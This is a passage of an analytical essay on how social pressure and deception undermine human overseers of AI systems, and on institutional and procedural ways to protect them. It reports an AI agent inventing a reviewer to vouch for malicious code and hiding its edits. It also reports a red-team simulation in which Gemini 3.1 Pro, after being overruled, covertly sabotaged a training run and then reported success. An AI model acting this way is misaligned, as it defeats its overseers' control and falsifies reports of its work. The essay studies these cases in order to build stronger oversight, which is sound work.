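Pressure would account for only part of that 64%. If the same overseer wrongly approved 3% of dangerous requests without pressure, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 such requests would be 46%. If later safeguards had an independent 90% chance of stopping each wrongly approved action, the chance that at least one harmful action went ahead would fall from 64% to about 10%.

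Real attempts are not independent. An overseer who has refused the same request four times may suspect a trick and refuse the fifth without hesitation, or she may be tired and wonder whether she is being unreasonable. Overseers also differ, so an average of 5% could describe a team in which everyone occasionally gives way or one in which a single person always does. Each row of the following table starts from the same average of 5% and allows 20 attempts.

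| What happens | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|
| The chance stays at 5% each time | 64% |
| The overseer grows suspicious, and the chance halves after each refusal | 10% |
| The overseer tires, and the chance rises by one percentage point after each refusal | 96% |
| One person in a team of 20 always approves and the rest never do; all attempts go to one person chosen at random | 5% |
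| The same team, with one attempt made on each person | 100% |

The last two rows show why the choice of overseer can matter more than persistence. Pressing a firm person 20 times achieves nothing, but one request to each member of the team is certain to reach the person who gives way. An attacker who knew the team could go straight to that person. The agent in the AISI incident researched the project's maintainers, so it is realistic to expect attackers to put some effort into choosing a target.

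Attempts also stop if someone exposes them. Let *q* be the probability that a refused attempt leads to exposure and ends the campaign. Even if the attacker never gives up, the chance of eventual success is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* still at 0.05, this is about 51% if one refusal in 20 leads to exposure, and about 10% if half of them do. An overseer who refuses stops only that attempt, but she may prevent later ones if she also reports it.

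But exposing a false account doesn't necessarily end the campaign. When someone publicly challenged the agent's malicious change in the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. If it had, the next overseer would have seen a stranger's first request, with nothing to connect it to the previous one.

### Deception about the action itself

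An AI system that can deceive the overseer about what an action does may have no need of social pressure.

Another simulation by Lynch and colleagues supports this view. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a research agent at an AI company, objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal features linked to introspection. The project lead overruled it and restricted its posting in the discussion channel. Gemini reasoned that the team would restart a cancelled run, so it secretly replaced a data file with zeros. Training then finished normally without making the change the lead had approved, and Gemini reported success. The published account does not describe any attempt by Gemini to recruit a colleague who had also raised doubts.

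Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly in a single run, and the remaining ten never did in a combined 200 runs. The researchers had searched for situations that produce such failures, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. In the run described above, the model admitted what it had done when the lead asked whether the summary had left out any local changes.

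How much pressure adds depends on how often deception fails. Suppose deception about the action works 80% of the time, and pressure works on 5% of the overseers who see through it. Pressure then raises the total success rate from 80% to 81%. But if better inspection tools mean that deception works only 5% of the time, the same pressure raises the total from 5% to almost 10%. So the better overseers can see what a system is doing, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from pressure.

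In some decisions, little can be hidden from the overseer. The case managers at naviHealth knew their patients' condition and reportedly came under pressure to follow the algorithm anyway. People who want an approval may also be unable or unwilling to falsify anything. The programmer in the login example can't hide that her change loosens the rule on customer records, but she can keep asking what is holding it up.

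Deception and pressure can also work together, as when the agent in the AISI incident invented a reviewer to vouch for its malicious code. If a false approval leads the real reviewer to read less closely, she is more likely to miss the malicious part. If an AI system deceives one real reviewer, her sincere approval then puts pressure on the next reviewer.

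## Making the overseer's role independent

An organisation can't stop people from asking an overseer for an approval, but it can limit what they can do to her if she refuses. Their power over her depends on who appoints, instructs, pays, assesses and can dismiss her. If the manager who wants a release today also writes the overseer's annual assessment, the overseer risks a worse assessment by delaying the release. An independent overseer still has a boss, but the people who want a particular approval can't reward or punish her for the decision.

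### What the AI Act gives overseers

The EU's AI Act deals mostly with an overseer's power over the AI system. *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

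Neither article mentions the overseer's pay, forbids instructions about a particular case or protects her from dismissal. A court could sensibly decide that someone who fears for her job lacks the necessary authority. But Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and an employer could argue that this covers reporting lines and bonuses. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams tend to assume that an organisational chart proves they have met the requirement. The chart may show only that the overseer reports to the person who wants the approval.

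Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU delayed them partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October these bodies had published one, on quality management. The remaining standards could still address an overseer's independence.

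The Act also puts some duties on the wrong party. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the supplier must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, although some of the causes lie in the deployer's organisation. The mismatch is worse for social pressure, because a supplier can add a reject button but can't change who decides the overseer's promotion.

### Protection from instructions and dismissal

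European privacy law does more to protect data protection officers, who monitor whether an organisation handles personal data lawfully. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer must ensure that the officer receives no instructions about how to do this work, and may not dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She also reports directly to top management. This matters because a middle manager could otherwise soften her warnings. Most of Boeing's certifiers, by contrast, had to go through managers to reach the FAA's specialists.

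The ban on dismissal is hard to enforce because few employers admit to dismissing someone for doing her job. In the Court of Justice's *Leistritz* (2022), a German company had dismissed its data protection officer less than six months after she took on the role, citing a plan to outsource the work. Under the GDPR alone, she would have had to argue that this was a pretext. German law is stricter and allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal is unrelated to her duties. The German courts that heard the facts held that the reorganisation was not a serious enough reason.

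The Court of Justice accepted the stricter German rule but held that national law can't force an employer to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or fails to do the job.

The strongest protection against dismissal applies to data protection officers in the EU's own institutions. An institution can dismiss its officer early only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In January, the EDPS (2026) adopted binding rules on how institutions must request that consent. According to PPC Land's *EU watchdog tightens grip on data privacy officers with dismissal veto power*, the only permitted ground is that the officer no longer meets the conditions for the role. An outside body therefore checks the reason before the officer loses her post, whereas under the ordinary GDPR rule she has to challenge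 the dismissal afterwards. An overseer who knows she has this protection should be less frightened by hints about her future in the job.

Legal protection has not removed interference. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national privacy authorities, surveyed organisations and their officers. In the median country, 13.8% of respondents said that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the law forbids. No more than 4.35% of respondents in any country reported dismissal or punishment. However, most respondents were organisations describing their own conduct, and organisations gave more favourable answers than officers did. On average, 61% of organisations and 47% of officers said that the organisation followed the officer's opinions very well.

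These figures show that an employer can break the rule, or misunderstand it, without being stopped. They can't show whether the GDPR reduced interference, because the survey had no comparison group of similar officers without protection. The EDPB recommends that officers be able to collect evidence of interference, which would help AI overseers too.

A data protection officer also has less power than an AI overseer. The officer monitors and advises, but her employer can act against her advice. The AI Act requires that an overseer be able to stop the system, but its oversight articles don't protect her if she does. She needs that protection as well as the power to stop the system.

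### Appointment, pay and assessment

Even if an employer can't tell a reviewer what to decide, it can choose a reviewer who rarely objects. After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit. The Act also makes it illegal for supervisors at makers of large aircraft to interfere with a certifier's work, including through harassment, threats or conflicting duties.

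The law did not end the pressure. In 2025, the FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to sign off on an aircraft after the Act took effect. One case isn't enough to tell whether such pressure has become rarer, and the ban does give certifiers something definite to report. But Boeing still pays its certifiers, and a disappointing salary is harder to identify as interference than a threat. That may be why the expert panel that examined Boeing was still worried about salaries and furlough rankings.

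Company auditors are more independent of the people they check. In the United States, a committee of independent directors must appoint and oversee a listed company's outside auditor and set its fee, so the finance chief whose figures are under review can't simply replace an auditor who objects. The fee still comes from the company, and the auditor still hopes to keep the client.

An experiment on pollution audits provides the best evidence that such arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried a different system for two years in a randomly chosen group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid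 auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed appointment, pay and assessment together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The auditors probably lied mainly to win repeat business, which is closer to bribery than to social pressure. The result is still encouraging for oversight because the new system took away the factory's power to reward auditors for convenient answers, and an overseer's manager often has the same power over the overseer.

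Rotation limits how long a relationship can develop. US law requires the partner who leads an audit to hand over after five years, and EU law generally requires banks and listed companies to change audit firms after ten, with some extensions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to apply term limits or rotation to the oversight of automated systems. Research on changing audit firms has produced mixed results, partly because a new auditor knows less about the client at first. A software company could reduce this problem by moving a reviewer between teams while keeping her on the kind of system she knows.

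How an employer measures overseers' performance can undo all of these protections. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), an automated system matched tax records against welfare claims and produced debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded quantity over accuracy, and many staff processed notices without a proper review. The targets put pressure on staff without any manager having to ask for a particular approval. naviHealth's 1% target reportedly worked in a similar way. An employer can remove this pressure by assessing overseers on the quality of a sample of their decisions, including refusals, and by assigning that assessment to someone who is not responsible for output.

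| Role | Who appoints | Protection from interference | Who pays | Dismissal | Can withhold approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Deployer | None stated | No rule | No rule | Yes |
| Data protection officer under the GDPR | Employer | No instructions on the task | Employer, which may not penalise her for doing the job | Not for doing the job | No, advises only |
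| Data protection officer in an EU institution | Institution | No instructions on the task | Institution, which may not penalise her for doing the job | Only with the EDPS's consent | No, advises only |
| US aircraft certifier | Manufacturer, with FAA approval | Ban on interference by supervisors | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, within whistleblower law | Yes |
| Outside auditor of a US listed company | Independent directors | Ban on improper influence by managers | Company, on terms the independent directors set | Independent directors | Yes |

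### A right to refuse and the ability to use it

Some industries give every worker the power to stop work. A 2013 US rule for offshore oil and gas requires operators to let any worker stop a task that poses an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". People told to stop must do so at once, and a designated person decides when it is safe to resume. By contrast, the work groups at Boeing's 737 factory could only ask their managers for a pause.

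The offshore rule makes it easier to stop than to start again. Similarly, a person overseeing an AI agent could have the authority to pause it herself, while only a named manager could restart it. The success of such a rule depends heavily on what happens to the first overseer who stops something expensive and turns out to be wrong. If she suffers for it, her colleagues will learn that they don't have this authority in practice.

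Poland's employment service shows that managers can keep overseers from using a power they formally hold. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers had the authority to change its classifications. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the system, so removing the pressure from managers would have solved only part of the problem.

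Overseers may also favour their employer when no one threatens them. The EDPS describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implied. A ban on instructions would not prevent this, because overseers can guess what their employer wants.

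Even complete formal independence may not be enough if the overseer depends on other people to carry out its decisions. No shareholder or manager could dismiss OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its decision to remove Sam Altman as CEO had little force once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

An organisation could check whether overseers can really refuse by counting how often they do and how many of the refusals stand, and by looking at how the people who refused fared at their next pay review. The number of refusals alone doesn't show whether overseers feel free to refuse. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed with nearly all of the recommendations, or they may have felt unable to disagree. The later careers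 of the officers who did disagree would be better evidence of whether they were free to do so.

### Whom an overseer should answer to

An overseer whom nobody can punish may still have to explain her decisions. Psychologists call this accountability, and its effect depends on who will hear the explanation. In a 1983 study summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, Philip Tetlock had people express opinions they expected to justify to someone else. Those who knew this person was liberal or conservative moved their stated views toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not know the person's views did not shift their own, but they thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate a critic's objections.

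In another of Tetlock's experiments, about a murder trial, knowing they would be held accountable improved how people handled the evidence only if they knew before seeing it. People who find out later already have a position to defend. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested three related predictions: people adopt their audience's views if they know them, criticise their own reasoning if they don't, and defend themselves if they are already committed.

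Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their decisions than about particular outcomes. Few workplaces meet all these conditions. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

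The reviewer should answer to a small panel with technical knowledge and no stake in the release. A manager who wants the release is a poor audience because she knows what he hopes to hear, and a safety department that praises every refusal pushes her toward refusing. The panel would pick some of her decisions at random and ask how she reached them. She should know about the panel before she starts, and its members should change often enough that she can't learn their preferences. The panel should also accept that she may change her mind during a review, or she will spend her effort defending her first impression.

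The experiments don't prove that such a panel would work. Their participants had no careers at stake, and more complex thinking is not always more accurate. Lerner and Tetlock describe cases in which accountable people made worse judgements because they tried to use irrelevant information. At work, people also answer to several audiences at once. *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with advertising professionals, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, whether or not it was the most accurate. An overseer who explains her decisions to a neutral panel may still care more about her manager's opinion. The panel will help much more if it also assesses her work in place of the manager.

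### What an insulated overseer loses

Isolating an overseer from everyone who might pressure her would also isolate her from people with information she needs, such as a colleague who knows of a safeguard elsewhere in the system or users locked out by a change. Without that information, she will more often be too strict or too lenient, and she may not find out about her mistakes.

Isolation can also make the job worse, and bored, lonely overseers are unlikely to stay careful for long. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, treat oversight as a question of work design, which covers a job's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. They ran four small workshops where psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check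 everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the system reached its grades, a chance to contribute something that mattered, and contact with other overseers. The participants faced no social pressure, so the workshops can't show how much contact is safe.

Outsiders who are independent of an organisation may be hard to pressure into approving its system, but they may also be unable to influence it. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

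An insulated overseer can also become too cautious. Suppose, to simplify, that she considers only the consequences for herself. Refusing costs her an amount *r* in complaints and bad feeling. Approving a harmful action costs her *L* if someone traces it to her, which happens with probability *d*. If *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, she is better off refusing when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *r*, or in other words when

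*p* > *r* / (*dL*)

Now suppose that her organisation wants her to refuse any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, and that *L* is 50.

| Cost of refusing (*r*) | Chance that someone traces a harmful approval to her (*d*) | She refuses when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% |

In the first row, she approves actions with a 5% to 20% chance of harm that she ought to refuse. The organisation can correct this by making refusal easier for her or by checking approvals more often. But if refusing has no downside for her and she still takes the blame for bad approvals, she does best to refuse everything that carries any risk. Real overseers also care about doing the job well, which weakens this effect. An organisation that protects refusals should still check whether they were justified, because a panel that examines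 only approvals would make excessive refusal worse.

An overseer can be sincerely wrong, so someone must be able to correct or replace her. The limit in *Leistritz* is a good model because it allows dismissal for incompetence but not for unwelcome decisions. This distinction is hard to apply when a manager regards the unwelcome decisions as proof of incompetence. An outside body that approves dismissals can ask the manager for evidence from a fair sample of the overseer's work.

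### Passing on evidence without the threat

An organisation can let information reach the overseer while keeping most rewards and threats away from her. One way is to send complaints and requests to someone else, such as a release coordinator. In the login example, the coordinator would answer the programmer's messages about the delay and tell the reviewer only what bears on the decision, namely that the release is at five and that a delay would leave the login fault in place for another day. The reviewer would send her question about customer records back through the coordinator. She would not need to know who was impatient or how senior they were.

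The coordinator should pass on details that count as evidence, such as how many users have separately reported the same problem, even if the reviewer never reads their angry messages. He should also describe the relevant experience of anyone who vouches for a change, without naming them. In a small team the reviewer will probably guess who it is, so the arrangement works better in larger organisations.

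This design moves some of the pressure onto the coordinator, who might start leaving out inconvenient evidence or describing every request as urgent. The organisation can reduce this risk by keeping the original messages and letting the reviewer ask for them. The assessment panel could also compare some of the originals with the summaries. Bullying the coordinator achieves less than bullying the reviewer, because the coordinator can't approve anything.

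Overseers can also get advice from one another. A reviewer who is unsure about the access rule could consult a reviewer from another team, who has no stake in the release and won't have to work with the impatient programmer. This would provide some of the peer contact that the workshop participants wanted.

Managers who have no legitimate way to disagree with a refusal will look for an informal one. For some kinds of action, an organisation can let a senior manager overrule a reviewer's refusal if he records the decision and his reasons under his own name. The refusal then stays on the record, and the manager has less reason to press the reviewer to change it. Employers often neglect such records. In the EDPB's survey, only 34.6% of respondents in the median country said that their organisation always documented its reasons for departing from the data protection officer's advice. Software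 could enforce the rule by blocking the action until the manager enters his reasons.

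## Rules for the moment of decision

Even if nobody can punish an overseer for refusing, she still has to answer the person who wants an approval by five o'clock. A procedure tells her what to do next, so she doesn't have to think of an excuse for delay while someone waits. It also makes the delay less personal, because it is easier to tell a finance director that she calls everyone back than to tell him she doubts he is real.

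### Criteria written in advance

Before any request arrives, the organisation writes down the criteria an action must meet and the evidence the overseer has to see. In the login example, one rule might be that nobody may widen access to customer records without a written reason and a test. When the impatient messages come, the reviewer checks the change against that rule and sees that it fails. Written criteria counter pressure that lowers a standard a little at a time, because the reviewer can't give in without noticing that she is breaking a rule.

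Aviation and nuclear power have long used standardised checklists, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, but a written standard does not remove social pressure. The FAA found that Boeing's certifiers in South Carolina had applied theirs under pressure, and nearly all of Hofling's nurses set out to give the drug despite written rules. People also often skip items on a checklist. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Software could disable the approve button until the reviewer has answered each question, though she could still tick boxes without looking.

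Criteria take time to write, and they don't cover situations the writers didn't foresee. An attacker who knows the criteria can design an action that meets them all. The criteria can also make reviewers feel obliged to approve any action that meets them. The organisation should therefore call them minimum conditions and tell reviewers that they may refuse an action that meets every one.

### Judgements recorded before discussion

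Each reviewer writes down a verdict and the main reason for it, and the software hides other people's verdicts and comments until she submits her own. This counters conformity, according to laboratory experiments. Asch's participants made far fewer errors when they wrote their answers, and so did Deutsch and Gerard's when they committed themselves to an answer before learning what the group thought. Participants were judging lines, mostly among strangers, so the size of the effect in a workplace is uncertain.

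One drawback is that two reviewers may each spend an hour finding the same fault. Another is that committing to a verdict can make a reviewer stubborn. She will find it easier to change her mind if she records her doubts and a rough probability instead of only a verdict, and if she may revise this record as long as the first version stays on file.

Keeping both versions can also help the organisation detect pressure that reviewers miss, as the financial officers in the earlier experiment often did. If a team's verdicts regularly shift from refusal to approval after one manager joins the discussion, and nobody can point to new evidence, that pattern is a sign of pressure.

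### Confirming the request through a second channel

In a second-channel check, the overseer confirms a request using contact details that the requester did not supply, such as the number in the company directory. This check is meant to catch impersonators, and such a call would probably have exposed the fake finance chief at Arup. Asking the caller for personal details is a much weaker check, because the people who attacked Marks and Spencer had such details ready.

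Ringing the manager back to check a request takes a few minutes, or much longer if the manager is on a plane. The bigger obstacle is embarrassment. If overseers ring back only when they are suspicious, every call implies an accusation, and they will avoid calling senior people. Ringing back for every request above a certain level of risk, including the chief executive's, removes that implication. The approval software could also do the check for them by sending a prompt to the manager's registered phone.

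The contact list has to be somewhere the AI agent can't edit, and the agent must not be able to send messages from the manager's account. Even then, the check establishes only who is asking, and a real manager will confirm that he wants the approval. The check doesn't work for unknown accounts on a public project, so the reviewer should give their opinions no weight until someone can vouch for the accounts.

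### A waiting period for urgent requests

An organisation can require a fixed wait, say 30 minutes, before anyone approves a high-risk action that comes with a deadline. In Hofling's hospital experiment, the caller posing as Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry. Many fraudsters say the same, because it leaves their targets no time to check. The wait also lets the overseer get away from the person pressuring her. In Milgram's laboratory, obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room.

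Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue for deliberate friction of this kind in AI agents, at points where people can inspect, contest or halt what an agent is doing. They base the argument on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and do not measure how many bad approvals a pause prevents. They also point out that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. An overseer who spends the half hour answering other messages gains little from the pause.

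Whether to require a wait depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose that 2% of urgent requests are harmful, that a wait exposes a quarter of those, and that each harmful approval would do 1,000 units of harm. The wait then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 5 units of harm per request, so it is worthwhile only if the delay does less harm than that. Delaying the repair of a security hole that attackers are already using would probably do more, so such repairs would need a faster route. The wait should apply only to approvals, so that an overseer can pause an agent at once.

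### A log of everyone who contacted the overseer

The log records who contacted the overseer about a pending action, when, how and what they wanted. It makes private pressure visible to others, so a manager has to consider how a third message will look to an assessment panel. It also helps people connect attempts that would otherwise look separate. The next reviewer can see that a colleague refused the same request an hour ago, and a security team can see that four supporters wrote from similar addresses, as the OpenJS council noticed with its suspicious volunteers.

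After an incident, investigators can read the log of contacts with the overseer. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents provide for independent review and access to the relevant records. But the log can't show how much each contact affected her, and people who know about it may speak to her in person or by phone instead. She can reduce that gap by noting calls and conversations herself, which also lets her politely tell a persistent caller that she will have to write the call down. The log can also discourage a junior colleague from raising an honest worry. The organisation can reduce this problem by making clear that contacting her is allowed.

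### A colleague free to dissent

In both Asch's and Milgram's experiments, people resisted far more often when someone else did too. An organisation that wants this effect could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an appointed objector works as well as a sincere one.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality &amp; Health, 2018) includes Nemeth's account of an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also preferred a low sum, while a third either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance so that they were identical. When participants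 later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate had mostly thought of further support for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment, which measured the solutions people produced instead of their thoughts. The group knew the real opinions of some devil's advocates but not others. Sincere dissent did better than every kind of devil's advocate. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

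These experiments measured thinking, and no participant was trying to refuse a boss. An appointed objector may still be useful for finding mistakes. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared 25 groups and found that those with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than those that debated two opposing plans, but took longer. The comparison included no sincere dissenters.

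An organisation can't order people to disagree sincerely, but it can make those who already disagree more likely to say so. It can ask every reviewer for their most serious worry before the discussion starts, and it can choose the second reviewer from a team with no stake in the release. A dissenter doesn't have to be right to help, since even a wrong objection reduced conformity to the majority in Asch's experiment. But each objection takes time to answer, and colleagues may stop listening to someone who objects to everything.

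### Training in refusal and speaking up

In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The flight engineer on one of them had asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said it was and continued the take-off. Airlines later trained junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen. Hospitals have adopted similar courses. Trainees practise stating a concern, repeating it if the senior person dismisses it, and then taking it to someone else.

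The accident is good evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show that the training solves it. Evidence from medicine is limited. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, found two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training, and three others in which more people only felt able to. Such feelings are a poor substitute for observed behavior, since nearly everyone who only heard Hofling's scenario described said they would refuse. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) still found little research on how to improve speaking up in healthcare.

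Rehearsal probably helps most with the fear of confrontation, because an overseer who has a sentence ready doesn't have to compose one in front of her manager. But training is easier than changing who writes her assessment, so there is a danger that a company could send reviewers on a course, change nothing else, and then blame the reviewer who gave in.

### What a second approver adds

Under a two-person rule, an action goes ahead only if two people approve it. Suppose that each reviewer, under pressure, wrongly approves a dangerous action with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, both do so with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so adding the second reviewer cuts the risk by four fifths.

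Their errors will usually overlap. Correlation measures how much, from 0 if one reviewer's mistake reveals nothing about the other's to 1 if they always make the same mistakes. With correlation ρ, the probability that both wrongly approve is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

At ρ = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers make the mistake is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the figure for independent reviewers. If the first reviewer makes the mistake, the second has a 60% chance of making it too, compared with 20% if they were independent.

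The rule also blocks some harmless work. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of harmless actions, two independent reviewers both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them, so the rule blocks 19%. The table assumes the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Correlation between the reviewers | Dangerous actions that both approve | Harmless actions that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% |
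| 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Among 1,000 requests of which ten are dangerous, a single reviewer would let two dangerous ones through and block 99 harmless ones. Two independent reviewers would let through an average of 0.4 dangerous requests and block 188 harmless ones. That tradeoff may be good for an action that exposes customer records and very bad for a spelling correction.

Two reviewers' errors can have a correlation of 0.5 even if neither copies the other. Suppose one dangerous action in nine has a flaw so well hidden, or a manager so insistent, that both reviewers are certain to approve it. On the other eight, each errs independently 10% of the time. Each reviewer then approves 20% of dangerous actions, and 12% get past both. Reviewers who share a manager, a deadline, a training course or an AI-written summary will have some cases like this. A third reviewer who shares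 the same things won't help with those cases.

Many hospitals apply the two-person rule by requiring a second nurse to check a drug before the first one gives it. One classic comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, according to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. If the second check caused the whole difference, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors that one nurse would have missed, compared with 80% for the independent reviewer in the calculation above.

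Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged the evidence insufficient to show that double checking reduces errors. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. Across the studies, nurses did them between 52% and 97% of the time.

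A later study shows why a second signature may add so little. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. Most nurses did the required checks, but hardly ever independently. The first nurse usually told the second what to expect, and a check done that way was no better than a single nurse working alone.

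Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses did a second check that no rule required, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning. Nurses may have been more attentive when they chose to check, or the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful to begin with. The study was observational, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Social reasons also make the second nurse less useful. Zhao and colleagues report that each nurse may rely on the other, and that juniors hesitate to question a senior's preparation. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English hospital trust whose policy was so ambiguous that nurses in a focus group misunderstood the second signature. They thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe, when it was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings.

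These results are stronger evidence against second signatures as hospitals collect them than against independent checks, which hospitals have rarely carried out. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, still recommends double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. For AI oversight, that means keeping the two-approver rule for high-risk actions, specifying what the second approver must verify, and giving her the original evidence before she hears the first approver's conclusion. The two should also report to different managers, because otherwise one insistent person can pressure them both.

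### Handing the approval to an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't risk losing a promotion or disappointing colleagues. MIT Sloan recommends "judge agents", AI systems that criticise other systems' output, partly because a model that keeps arguing can wear down a human checker. GitHub already lets projects count an approval from its own AI reviewer, as the first section described.

Language models also change their answers when they learn what others think. They feel no embarrassment, so they must do this out of habits picked up in training or because they treat other opinions as evidence, as *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) points out. The resulting approval is just as harmful. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when their votes were public.

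*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an overseer's job. Six fairly small open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, judged whether content was safe, then judged the same items again after reading messages from six invented peers. When the peers wrongly called harmless content unsafe, the models' average false-alarm rate was 87.5%, compared with 56.5% when the peers abstained. A majority vote of the six models did worse than their average, flagging every harmless item.

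Pressure in the other direction, toward approving harmful content, had much less effect. When the peers called harmful content safe, the average model's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. A single message from a supposed senior authority was more dangerous. It overturned 99.4% of correct verdicts on harmful content by one Qwen model, 75.8% by Llama, about a third by two other models, and none by the remaining two. Telling the most easily swayed model to think independently restored only 44% of the verdicts it had changed.

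Larger models can also be swayed by claims that others agree. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a task that required linking three facts in a noisy log to find an identifier. Every prompt included a wrong guess. In some, the model also read that two or more named AI systems would check its work and had unanimously agreed on that guess. Gemini's accuracy fell as low as 59% and GPT-5.4's fell much further, while Claude's did not change. Because the wrong guess was in every prompt, the claimed agreement seems to have caused the drop.

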